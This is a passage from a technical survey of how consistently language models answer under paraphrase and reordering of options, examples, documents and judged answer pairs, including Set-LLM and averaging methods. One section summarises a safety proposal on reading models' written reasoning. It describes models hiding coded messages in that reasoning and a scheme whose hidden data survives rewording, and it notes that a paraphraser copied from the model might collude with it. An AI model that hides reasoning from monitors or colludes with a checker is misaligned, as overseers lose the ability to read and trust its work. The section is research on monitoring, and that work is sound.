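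To correct the result, the tester needs to know both the checker's error rate and how often the model changes its answer on faulty pairs, which requires finding some of those pairs. If the tester knows only the 8% and the 9.4%, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.5%, if the model changed its answer on every faulty pair, to 10.2%, if it changed none of them.

The error also makes improvements look smaller. If a new model changes its answer on only 1% of true paraphrases, the observed rate falls to 5.7%, so a fivefold improvement looks like less than a twofold one. If the new model also gets better at detecting differences in meaning and changes its answer on 90% of the faulty pairs, the observed rate is 8.1%. Training a model to be consistent on such pairs would teach it to ignore real differences, as with the image classifiers that were too stable.

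Measures that count a question as inconsistent if any of its wordings gets a different answer are even more sensitive to faulty rewordings. If each rewording independently has an 8% chance of being faulty, 44% of questions with seven rewordings will have at least one faulty rewording.

Error rates in rewordings vary widely. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 rewordings that changed a logical connective, such as "exactly when" for "if and only if", and found that 47% were wrong. Some of the mistakes they caught turned a one-way implication into a two-way one. In MathCheck, a published mathematics benchmark, they found a faulty paraphrase in only 4 of 129 groups, but removing those four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth among the models they compared.

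They found these errors by comparing the models' answers, as they did for their own theorems. This takes little work, but models can share a weakness, and a sound rewording that most of them reject looks the same as a faulty one. Removing every such rewording from a benchmark without reading it would also remove the best evidence of inconsistency. Thomas and Thomas had a person approve each repair.

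People do not always agree on whether a rewording keeps a question's category either. In the study by Casadio and colleagues, two annotators judged that between 70% and 88% of Vicuna's rewordings kept their category, depending on the annotator and the data set. Across all types of rewording, their agreement on which ones kept it was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Casadio and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to the category, because it is often unclear whether a question asks if the chatbot is human.

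### Assuming that the relation exists

Matta and colleagues' 2026 paper on confidence instead assumes an equivalence relation over all questions and answers, which groups those with the same meaning into classes. A model's confidence is then a number assigned to a class of questions and a class of answers, not to particular texts.

This assumption makes several requirements exact. Two wordings of a question must get the same confidence, with no tolerance to choose, because they are the same question. Exactly one class of answers is correct, so the confidences for all classes must add up to 1. Confidences for questions that depend on each other must also follow the rules of probability. For instance, a model must not be more confident about a two-step question than about its second step once it has the answer to the first.

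These requirements reveal errors that are otherwise hard to define. Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen model each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times, and each time asked how likely its answer was to be right. They averaged the stated confidence within each class of answers and added up the averages. On average, the sum differed from 1 by about 5, so the model was often almost certain of several incompatible answers to the same question.

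Without an equivalence relation, this sum has no clear meaning. In the bridge example, the answers equivalent to "around 1900" make up 70% of the total, those equivalent to "in the early 1900s" make up 100%, and those equivalent to "around 1910" make up 70%. These shares add up to 240%, although the model's behaviour is ordinary.

In practice, Matta and colleagues have to approximate the relation. They use the ParaRel templates for questions. For answers, a language model reads the replies one at a time and adds each to an existing group or starts a new one. Each reply goes into exactly one group, so the groups never overlap, even when the meanings do. As with Kuhn and colleagues' method, the result can depend on which reply comes first. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that the model may wrongly split or merge answers, and cite an audit that found similar methods to be about 94% accurate.

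### Why one safety proposal left it out

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) considers paraphrase invariance for a different purpose. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text to check what a model is doing. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without passing through readable text, so measuring it requires deciding which text counts as readable.

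Sheffield and colleagues discuss the option of having a second program reword the reasoning after every step or every few steps. If the model performs and behaves about as well with the reworded text, it probably does not depend on a hidden code in its choice of words. This is a relation between two runs, one with the original reasoning and one with the reworded version.

They did not make this a requirement because nobody can check it before training a model, and they wanted a measure that developers can work out in advance from the model's design and training plan. Current models also may not satisfy strong forms of it, and it is hard to predict whether future models will.

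The second reason again concerns the definition of sameness. Sheffield and colleagues cite a finding that rewording can make a model's reasoning moderately worse, for example by removing hedging words such as "maybe". Whether that counts against the model depends on whether "maybe" is part of the meaning. Sheffield and colleagues also ask what a strong paraphraser should do with a 20-digit number that has no clear source in the text. Replacing it with a random number could destroy a hidden message, but it could also destroy a real intermediate result.

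Paraphrase invariance also does not guarantee that the text is honest. Sheffield and colleagues describe a system that encodes arbitrary data in the meaning of sentences, so that rewording them leaves the data intact. The system would pass the test even though its sentences had nothing to do with what it was computing. They still recommend that companies measure paraphrase invariance. Choosing a paraphraser is also difficult, because a weak one may miss important details, and a strong one, such as a copy of the model under test, might cooperate with that model.

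## How the order of options, examples and documents changes answers

Reorderings are easy to define, whereas nobody has an exact definition of which questions are paraphrases of each other. A question with the options Lyon, Paris and Nice stays the same question if we list them as Paris, Nice and Lyon, and a program can produce all six orders without judging whether the meaning has changed. But a language model reads its input as a sequence, so even a set must be given to it in some order, and that order can affect the answer.

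### Outputs that stay and outputs that move

Suppose a model has to name the capital of France from the options A (Lyon), B (Paris) and C (Nice), and it answers B. If we reorder the options as A (Paris), B (Nice) and C (Lyon), it should now answer A. The letter changes because Paris has moved, while the chosen content stays the same. Write choice(x, π) for the text of the option that the model picks when the options of question x appear in the order π. The requirement is:

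for all questions x and all orders π and σ: choice(x, π) = choice(x, σ).

A function is permutation invariant if reordering its input leaves its output unchanged, and permutation equivariant if reordering its input reorders its output in the same way. In a multiple-choice question, the content of the chosen answer must be invariant, so its letter must change when the option moves. A model that always answers "A" violates this requirement because the content it chooses changes when a different option comes first. Most other requirements of equal outputs are satisfied by a constant model.

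Some replies should stay the same in one respect and change in another when the input is reordered. If a model summarises five documents and cites "document 2", reordering them should not change the content of the summary, but the cited number should match the document's new position. For a model that compares two answers, *LLMAdBench* (2026) gives the corresponding rule that swapping the answers should reverse a verdict for A or B and leave a tie unchanged.

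An equivariant calculation can produce an invariant choice. Suppose a model scores Lyon, Paris and Nice as 2, 5 and 1. If the scores are equivariant, reordering the options as Paris, Nice and Lyon gives 5, 1 and 2, and Paris scores highest both times. The choice depends on the order only when options tie for the highest score and the program picks whichever comes first. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, apply the same argument to the layers of a network and require the program to break ties by content.

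### From all orders to pairs

Reordering is an equivalence relation, so unlike loose rewording it never forces equal answers to different questions.

Four options can be listed in 24 orders. If the model does not choose the same option in every order, any two runs with different choices are a counterexample, so agreement across all orders is a 2-safety property. Checking it requires comparing only one reference order with each of the others, which takes 23 comparisons instead of 276 for all pairs. Being *correct* in every order is an ordinary safety property, since one wrong answer refutes it.

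Ten options can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so testers have to use a sample of the orders. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) use as many orders as there are options, arranged so that each option appears once in every position. A model may still fail in an order they did not try, so their results can understate the problem.

### Three measures that can disagree

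Suppose a model answers four questions in four orders each:

| Question | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The model's *average accuracy* over all orders is 8 out of 16, or 50%. Only question 1 is *correct in all orders*, which gives 25%. If the model picks the same wrong option for question 4 each time, the *share of unchanged predictions* is 50%, because its choice never changes for questions 1 and 4. The accuracy is 50% in each order, so comparing only the four accuracies would suggest that order has no effect.

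The share correct in all orders can never exceed either of the other two. The difference between it and the share of unchanged predictions is the share of questions that the model always gets wrong in the same way. Cheng and colleagues measured all three for LLaVA, a small model that answers questions about images, using 191 questions and every possible order of their options:

| Options and scoring | Average accuracy | Correct in all orders | Unchanged predictions |
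|---|---|---|---|
| With letters, model picks a letter | 40.3% | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| With letters, model picks the text | 44.7% | 23.0% | 46.1% |
| Without letters, model picks the text | 46.6% | 28.3% | 61.3% |

Between the first and last rows, the share of unchanged predictions rises by 44 points, but average accuracy rises by only six. Much of the added consistency comes from wrong answers that stay the same, which grow from 10% to 33% of the questions.

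Training can also make a model more consistent but less accurate. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, measure consistency as the share of eight random orders that produce a model's most common answer to a question. When they trained a small Qwen model on eight orders of each training example instead of one, its consistency on one set of mathematics problems rose from 78.0% to 83.2%, but its accuracy fell from 28.3% to 18.8%.

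As with reworded questions, each extra order gives the model another chance to fail, so scores for "correct in all orders" are comparable only between tests that use the same number of orders.

### Multiple-choice options

In 2023 Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka reported that reordering the options of multiple-choice questions could substantially change language models' performance. Small models from 2024 and 2025 were still sensitive to order. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options so that each appeared in every position, and counted a flip if any rotation changed the content of the option the model chose. They used 1,140 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 1,172 school science questions.

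| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: flips | Science: accuracy | Science: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

More accurate models mostly change their answers less often when the order changes, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on the knowledge questions and still changed its answers slightly more often.

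Newer models can look stable if a test reports only overall accuracy. In *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning about photographs, reordering the options changed the overall accuracy of three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, by at most 1.4 points. On single tasks the change reached 6.9 points. Neither figure measures how many answers changed.

Liu and colleagues studied decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Other software uses these models to route documents or choose an agent's next tool, often without a person checking the result. On hard knowledge questions, each of the ten models tested, some of them commercial, had a share of questions correct in every tested order that was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than its average accuracy. This relative loss grew with the number of options. When OpenAI's decision model sorted users' requests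 by intent, the share it got right in every tested order was 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2% with 151.

Part of that growth comes from the test itself, because Liu and colleagues tried 4 orders in one case and 151 in the other. A model with an independent 99% chance of being right in each order would keep 97% of its average accuracy if it had to be right in all 4 orders, and 22% if it had to be right in all 151. Real errors are not independent, so this calculation does not show how much of the loss is an artefact of the number of orders. Still, the percentages for the two cases are not directly comparable.

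Small instabilities also compound over several decisions. On web-navigation tasks with at least five steps, Mammoth, the most robust of the ten models, kept 88.8% of its average success at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. That is close to the 55% it would have kept if it had retained 88.8% at every step (0.888⁵ ≈ 0.55).

### Examples in the prompt

Users often put solved examples in a prompt to show a model what to do. Yao Lu and colleagues reported in 2021 that the order of these examples could strongly affect the results. Chu and colleagues measured the effect in three small models from Alibaba, Meta and Google, after ordinary fine-tuning on each task. Consistency over eight orders was 97% to 99% with 16 film reviews labelled positive or negative, and 44% to 68% with four worked examples of school mathematics. The comparison favours the reviews, because with only two possible labels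 the most common answer is always given in at least half of the orders.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, tested Llama 3 8B on two tasks, giving it two to six examples in every possible order and scoring each reply by its overlap with a reference text. With more examples, the average score generally rose, but the score for the worst order could fall. For more than half of the test items in one task and more than 80% in the other, some order scored at least 50% below that item's average. Two examples have 2 possible orders and six have 720, so the worst score would tend to fall as examples were added even if each order stayed as reliable as before.

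How the number of examples affects a model's sensitivity to their order depends on the task. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, compared models' accuracy across five random orders of the same examples. For classification, accuracy varied little between orders, in line with earlier findings that order matters less as examples accumulate. For reasoning tasks, where each example includes its solution steps, the variation grew with the number of examples.

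*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering twelve examples left the average margin between answer scores unchanged. Some parts of the networks gave more weight to late examples, and other parts cancelled this out. The margin could still have changed on individual prompts, with increases on some offsetting decreases on others.

### Retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and put them in the model's prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, gave Llama 3 8B five documents for each of 1,000 questions, kept the document with the answer in one position and reordered the other four. Reordering produced wrong answers at a rate of 50.8% when the document with the answer was first and 85.5% when it was fourth. The five documents totalled fewer than 1,000 tokens (word pieces), so overlong text cannot explain the errors. The rates probably include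 many questions that the model gets wrong in every order, since its accuracy on the full test set was only 45.8%.

Chu and colleagues tested three models with five documents, only one of which was relevant. On a set of quiz questions, the models' consistency across eight document orders ranged from 78% to 86%, and it fell as the context grew longer. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.5% when the relevant document came first and to 62.2% when it came last. Such placement is rarely possible in practice, because the system would have to know which document holds the answer.

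### Two answers in front of a judge

Developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues documented in 2023 that the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, showed 534 pairs to four small judges in both orders. Between 31.5% and 50.4% of the verdicts changed to the other answer. On a second data set with 1,802 pairs, the range was 17.2% to 37.9%.

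Larger or more recent judges also change their verdicts. In *LLMAdBench*, eight judges compared replies containing advertisements and broke the swap rule in 31.4% of cases on average. The most stable judge broke it in 24.4%.

A judge may also change its verdict without any swap, so these rates need a control. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, whereas swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts. But *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that two judges on a commercial platform gave mixed verdicts on about 21% and about 7.5% of items when they received identical input repeatedly, even with random sampling turned off.

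If a judge's verdict varies from run to run but does not depend on order, two runs disagree at most half the time. Random variation alone therefore cannot explain a higher rate of disagreement between orders. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini picked the same displayed position in both orders, and so reversed its verdict, for 78.7% of the pairs in one set of long texts.

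### A favourite position or general instability

A judge that always prefers the first answer is easy to describe and to correct. But a judge can also change its verdicts when the answers are swapped, even if it favours neither position overall. Suppose it picks whichever answer is shown first for 20% of pairs, whichever is shown second for another 20%, and the better answer for the rest. Across both orders it picks each position half the time, yet its verdict changes on 40% of pairs.

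*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the share of verdicts for one position is from one half. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If there are no ties, a distance of 0.192 means that at least 38.4% of verdicts change when the order is swapped. Gemini's distance of 0.002 sets no upper limit on how often its verdicts change.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges in seven languages and found that they favoured the first position. The effect varied with the language and with the quality the judges compared, such as truthfulness or naturalness, so a single correction for position would not suit every comparison.

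Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, give a formula that separates a judge's real preference from its preference for a position, if the position has the same effect on every pair. Suppose a judge picks answer A with odds of 4 to 1 when A comes first and 2 to 3 when A comes second. The formula is equivalent to two square roots:

- preference for A: √(4 × 2/3) ≈ 1.63, or a probability of 62%,
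- effect of coming first: √(4 ÷ 2/3) ≈ 2.45.

Putting an option first multiplies its odds of being chosen by 2.45, and putting it second divides them by 2.45. Testing only one order could not separate this position effect from a preference for the option itself, because odds of 4 to 1 could come from a strong preference for either A or the first position.

Position preferences seem to explain only part of the instability in answers to multiple-choice questions. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the correct answer "Mickey Mouse" stayed in second place while the other options changed places, and LLaVA switched to "Bugs Bunny". *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested this systematically on questions with 20 options. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Shuffling only the options that the model considered implausible, while keeping the plausible ones in place,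 still changed 15.3%.

Liu and colleagues estimated a model's preference for each position and corrected for it. Before the correction, the model's average accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the share of questions it answered correctly in every order. One correction method left this gap unchanged, and another raised it to 12.5 points. They conclude that most of the instability is specific to each question.

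Hanna and Feng found that one of the two problems can also shrink while the other barely changes. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering the knowledge questions, its accuracy was almost the same wherever the right answer was placed (the standard deviation across positions fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points). It still flipped on 53.3% of questions, compared with 54.7% before.

### When order carries information

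Requiring a model to give the same answer in every order makes sense only if the reordered items form a set, and not all multiple-choice options do. Of Hanna and Feng's 1,140 knowledge questions, 78 have an option that refers to the others, such as "all of the above". If this option moves to the top, there is nothing above it, and "both A and B" changes its meaning when other options take those letters. Such options can also make a model seem to prefer certain positions. They were the right answer to 41 questions, and in 37 of these they came last. When questions with such options were excluded, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on questions whose right answer came last rose from 77.4% to 82.6%.

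In a chronology, or a story in which one event explains the next, the order of events can decide the answer. "The patient took penicillin. The patient developed a rash" suggests an allergy, while the reverse order suggests that the rash came first. A model that answers questions about both versions in the same way fails to account for this difference.

It is less clear whether the order of ranked search results should affect the answer. The order reflects the search engine's estimate of relevance, which is useful evidence if the documents disagree. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the five retrieved documents for *Stable-RAG*, seven variants of Llama 3 8B lost between 0.3 and 5.7 points of accuracy. If the ranking counts as information, part of this loss may come from discarding it. A designer who considers the documents a set would treat the same loss as a defect.

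Reordering an argument's premises doesn't affect its validity, but reordering its steps usually can, because some steps depend on others. Suppose an argument has four steps: (1) n is even, (2) so n² is even, (3) m is odd, and (4) so n² + m is odd. Step 2 must follow step 1 and step 4 must come last, so three of the 24 orders are valid. "Both texts are valid orders of the same steps" is still an equivalence relation, so the requirement can cover these three orders and no others.

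*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reshuffling only the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. It also warns that the drop in accuracy can be smaller than the drop in the share of puzzles that a model solves in both orders.

Order can also help a model without carrying information about the answer. Chung and colleagues arranged solved geometry problems so that each led smoothly to the next, like the exercises in a textbook. With 16 examples, GPT-5.2 solved 80.4% of the test problems after a smooth sequence and 72.7% after a sequence of the same examples with abrupt jumps. The correct answer to a geometry problem does not depend on the order of the examples, so it still makes sense to require the same answer for every order. That requirement would be wrong for a chronology, where the correct answer does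 depend on order.

The specification therefore has to mark which parts of the input are sets. With round brackets for sequences and curly brackets for sets, a typical prompt is:

(instructions, {document 1, …, document 5}, question, {option 1, …, option 4}).

The five documents and four options allow 120 × 24 = 2,880 orders, and the model should choose the same content in all of them. Cheng and colleagues use a similar form, with a fixed beginning, a group of exchangeable units and a fixed end. They keep the order of words within each unit and test only reorderings that leave the expected answer unchanged. For pairs of book covers, they chose questions whose answer does not depend on which book comes first. "Do these books belong to the same genre?" would be one such question.

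Marking a chronology as a set in the specification requires wrong answers, while marking a set as a sequence makes the test miss real instability. A designer can often avoid the choice by writing the order into the items, such as a date on each medical note or a rank on each search result. The items then form a set, because a reader can restore the original order from the labels. Requiring the same answer for every order then also tests whether the model reads the dates instead of relying on the order in which the notes appear.

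## Models built to ignore order

Designers can change a language model so that its calculations don't depend on the order of a question's options. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) does this with existing language models and proves that the changed models give the same answer for every order.

### Where order enters a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A series of attention layers then replaces each token's list with a weighted average that draws on the lists of other tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. Between these averages, the model applies the same calculation to each token's list separately.

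An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so attention on its own would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same input. Designers add word order by giving each token a position number, which affects the weights, and by using a left-to-right (causal) mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

The prompt "Capital of France? Budapest Paris Answer:" has seven tokens, at positions 0 to 6, if "Budapest" splits into "Buda" and "pest" and every other word is one token. "Paris" is at position 5 and draws on "Buda" and "pest". Swapping the options moves "Paris" to position 3, where it draws on neither, while "Buda" and "pest" now draw on "Paris". All three tokens can end up with different lists of numbers, so the model may choose a different city.

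Removing only the position numbers does not make a model ignore order. Egressy and Stühmer cite a proof that a model can still reconstruct the whole order from the causal mask, because each token attends to one more token than the one before it.

### The four changes in Set-LLM

Set-LLM changes an existing model in four steps. The first two remove all order from the prompt, and the last two restore the useful part of it.

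1. Set every position number to 0.
2. Let every token in the prompt draw on every other token in the prompt. The reply keeps the left-to-right mask, because the model writes it one token at a time.
3. Number the tokens again, but start all options at the same number.
4. Stop the tokens of one option from drawing on the tokens of another.

In the example, the tokens then have these positions:

| Token | Position | Draws on |
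|---|---|---|
| Capital, of, France? | 0, 1, 2 | every token in the prompt |
| Buda | 3 | the question, "Buda", "pest", "Answer:" |
| pest | 4 | the question, "Buda", "pest", "Answer:" |
| Paris | 3 | the question, "Paris", "Answer:" |
| Answer: | 6 | every token in the prompt |

"Answer:" gets position 6 because the numbering resumes after the combined length of all options, here three tokens. That length doesn't depend on the order of the options. If we swap them, each token keeps its position and still attends to the same tokens.

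The first three steps make the answer independent of the order, but they lose the information about which words belong together. Suppose one prompt lists a traveller's opinions as "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another lists "Paris is awful" and "London is great". Both prompts contain the same words at the same positions, and every word draws on every other, so the model must reply to both in the same way. After the fourth step, "great" draws on "Paris" in the first prompt and on "London" in the second.

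Egressy and Stühmer measured the effect of each step on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using 1,172 four-option school science questions. They first trained each version on the task.

| Version | Average accuracy | Correct in all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Step 1 | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Steps 1 to 4 (Set-LLM) | 57.8% | 57.8% |

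After steps 1 and 2, the model ignores word order, so it gives the same answer whatever order the words are in, as required. But its accuracy is only seven points above random guessing.

### Why the answer stays the same

The proof shows, one layer at a time, that each token has the same list of numbers whatever order the options are in. This is true before the first layer because a token's initial list depends only on the token and its position.

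Suppose each token's list is the same in both orders before some layer. A token's new list depends on the current lists and on which tokens it may draw on. Two tokens are barred from drawing on each other only if they belong to different options of the same set, and moving whole options around does not change this. The new list is therefore an average of the same terms in a different order. For example, if "Answer:" gives "Buda", "pest" and "Paris" the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and their lists contain the single numbers 2, 1 and 5, then, leaving out the other tokens, the result is 0.2 + 0.2 + 3.5 = 3.9 in one order and 3.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.9 in the other. The calculations between the averages treat each token separately, so the lists also match after them.

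The model predicts the first token of its reply from the list of "Answer:", the last token of the prompt. This token is not in the set, so its position does not change either. The prediction is therefore the same for every order of the set, and the same argument applies to each later token of the reply.

The proof holds for any weights, so, as with networks that are monotone by design, nobody has to verify the requirement for each trained network. It does depend on the prompt, because labels such as (0) and (1) would reintroduce the order of the options. Egressy and Stühmer therefore removed them.

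### Accuracy and speed

The four steps disrupt a model that was trained without them, so Egressy and Stühmer first trained the changed models on about 10,000 examples of instructions and replies, and then on the questions for each test. They trained ordinary models in the same way for comparison. Training on the 10,000 examples raised Gemma 2B's accuracy on the science questions from 57.8% to 65.0% with Set-LLM, but only from 55.2% to 56.3% without it.

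The experiments used five base models, two from Google and three from Meta, and four sets of questions with two to five options. The table shows the results on the science questions. In the "vote" column, the ordinary model answers each question with the options in all 24 orders, and its most common answer is used.

| Base model | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, correct in all orders | Ordinary, vote | Set-LLM |
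|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.3% | 26.9% | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5% | 64.3% | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6% | 21.9% | 57.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2% | 53.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 64.5% | 85.3% | 84.1% |

Set-LLM had a higher average accuracy than the ordinary model in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. It was more accurate than voting in 16, and three of the four exceptions are in this table. Voting is also much slower. Gemma 2B took 358 seconds to answer the science questions once, 365 seconds with Set-LLM, and 8,621 seconds to answer them in all 24 orders for voting.

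### Rounding errors

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Egressy and Stühmer therefore ran their models in 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the 16-bit arithmetic they used for training, and saw no answers change. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of precision with a similar design in the image model LLaVA. They gave it 75 four-option questions, each with the options in all 24 orders. The original model kept the same choice in every order for 49% of the questions. With shared positions and separated options, this rose to 93% in 16-bit arithmetic and 100% in 32-bit arithmetic. Higher precision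 alone did not help, since the original model reached only 48% in 32-bit arithmetic.

Even with 32 bits, tiny differences in the probabilities remained, so two almost equally likely options could still change places. The differences disappeared, even with 16 bits, when the program added the terms in a fixed order based on the content of the options.

### The same design in other models

Cheng and colleagues adapted the design to three models that process images. Without retraining, the changes lowered average accuracy in 18 of 24 combinations of model and test. Cheng and colleagues recovered the loss by distillation, training the changed model to reproduce the probabilities that the original model gave to the options in their original order. This training did not need reordered examples, because the design already makes the model ignore the order of the options.

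Averaged over all tests, the share of questions answered correctly in every order rose from 53.3% to 62.5% with the changed design and to 65.6% after distillation. Average accuracy was 63.3% before and after the change in design, and 66.2% after distillation. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests in 16-bit arithmetic, and the distilled models made the same choice in every order on 98.2% of the questions. Their proof of invariance assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not rule out the changes in choice on the other 1.8%.

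They also tested swapping a whole image with the question about it. When neither part could use information from the other, the accuracy of one model, Qwen, fell from 79.3% to 56.5% on one set of questions. When each could use information from the other, accuracy was 79.9%. Invariance requires only that the rule treat both parts alike, so they don't need to be separated.

Liu and colleagues compared several designs for decision models, each starting from the same Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The ordinary version averaged 67.9% accuracy over seven tests but answered only 57.5% of questions correctly in every tested order. A method they call tree attention, which starts all options at the same position and separates them, scored 67.9% on both measures. Applying tree attention to the trained ordinary model without retraining gave 66.8%. Tree attention is invariant to order for the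 same reason as Set-LLM, and its results did not differ between orders in the tests. For questions with 151 options, its typical response time was 44 milliseconds, compared with 41 for the ordinary model.

A stricter design processes each option without access to the question and compares them only at the end. It is also invariant to the order of the options, but its accuracy was only 60.5%. On questions such as "Which of these is NOT a mammal?", it scored 44.4%, while the ordinary model scored 68.0%.

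### Averaging over orders

Designers can also leave the model unchanged and run it several times. The table compares the main methods for a question with five options.

| Method | Same answer in every order? | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders | Yes | 120 |
| Average over the rotations of the given order | Only if one order is a rotation of the other | 5 |
| Sort the options, then average over the rotations | Yes | 5 |
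| Sort the options | Yes | 1 |
| Train for stable answers | No guarantee | 1 |
| Shared positions and separated options | Yes, in exact arithmetic | 1 |

Averaging the probabilities of each option over all input orders makes the result exactly independent of order, because a new input order changes only the order of the runs. A vote over all orders works similarly but needs a rule for ties. Egressy and Stühmer broke ties at random, so a tied question could get different answers on different occasions.

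Rotations take far fewer runs. The rotations of A, B, C, D, E are the five lists that start at A, B, C, D or E and wrap around. The program runs the same five lists if the options arrive as B, C, D, E, A, but five entirely different ones if they arrive as B, A, C, D, E. The 120 possible orders form 24 groups of five, and the guarantee covers only orders within the same group.

On knowledge questions with ten options, Liu and colleagues found that the ordinary model's average accuracy was 17.1 points higher than the share of questions it answered correctly in every tested order. Averaging over the ten rotations cut this gap to 8.7 points, and averaging over eight random orders cut it to 7.8. The researchers suggest that rotations may preserve some of the bias because they keep the options in the same relative order.

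Another exact method scores each option alone, puts the best ones in a fixed order, and averages over the rotations of this shortlist. Its accuracy was 68.5%, slightly higher than tree attention's, but it processed 14 to 32 times as many tokens as the ordinary model.

### Training for stable answers

PEARL, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains a language model together with a second network that looks for the order of the prompt's examples that gives the worst results, and the language model learns from these orders. Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on four tasks it had not trained on, with four examples per prompt, in all 24 possible orders. Compared with ordinary training, PEARL raised the average score from 59.7 to 63.1 out of 100 and the score in the worst order from 30.6 to 39.6. Training on randomly shuffled examples raised the worst score only to 31.8. Even with PEARL, the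 worst order scored 23.5 points below the average.

Chu and colleagues use rewards instead. The model answers each question in eight orders, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The method combines two comparisons. The first, meant to reward stability, compares the average reward for a question with the average over all questions. The second, meant to reward accuracy, compares each answer's reward with the average for its question.

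Suppose the model is right in all eight orders of one question and in four of the eight orders of another. The averages are 1 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.75. A right answer to the first question scores 0.25 on the first comparison and 0 on the second. A right answer to the second question scores −0.25 and 0.5. With equal weights, both answers get 0.125, because the question's average always cancels out. Chu and colleagues used equal weights in their main experiments, so their method rewarded right answers in varied orders but gave no extra reward for agreement between orders.

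The reward method gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 combinations of model and data set, and higher consistency in 14. Most gains were small. The largest rise in consistency was from 81.2% to 84.7%, for Llama 3.2 3B on quiz questions. Ordinary fine-tuning used 2,000 examples in one order each, while the reward method used eight orders of each example, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

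### Can a model undo a shuffle?

In principle, a model could also put the options into a standard order itself before it chooses. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler task in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*. The model receives a description of how a list was shuffled, followed by the shuffled list, and has to restore the original order. They prove that a transformer with a left-to-right mask cannot do this in general, however many layers it has.

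Suppose that positions 1 to 3 describe the shuffle, positions 4 to 6 contain Nice, Paris and Lyon, and the original list was Lyon, Nice, Paris. The restored list must occupy three neighbouring positions, so Lyon must be at position 4 or earlier. But Lyon first appears at position 6, and position 4 cannot use information from later positions. More layers do not help because every layer has the same mask. Any shuffle that changes the order moves some item to a later position, and restoring the list means moving that item back to an earlier one.

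Three empty tokens at the end of the input remove the obstacle, and two layers are then enough:

1. Each city finds its original place in the description of the shuffle. Nice gets 2, Paris gets 3 and Lyon gets 1.
2. The first empty token copies the city with place 1, the second copies the city with place 2, and the third copies the city with place 3.

The empty tokens now contain Lyon, Nice and Paris, which is possible because they come after the whole list. Alur and colleagues call them scratch tokens, and the text of these tokens does not matter. The researchers suggest that writing out reasoning before an answer may help language models partly because it provides such space, even when the text is meaningless.

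Removing the mask also makes the task possible. Alur and colleagues trained small networks on lists of ten items. With the mask, the networks did no better than random guessing, and without it their errors were close to zero.

The theorem covers a simplified transformer made only of attention layers, and the scratch-token method shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. The theorem also does not rule out a model with a left-to-right mask that ignores the order of its options, because ignoring order does not require restoring a list. For example, a network could score each of several one-word options separately and select the highest-scoring one at the last token of the prompt.

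### Sorting the options first

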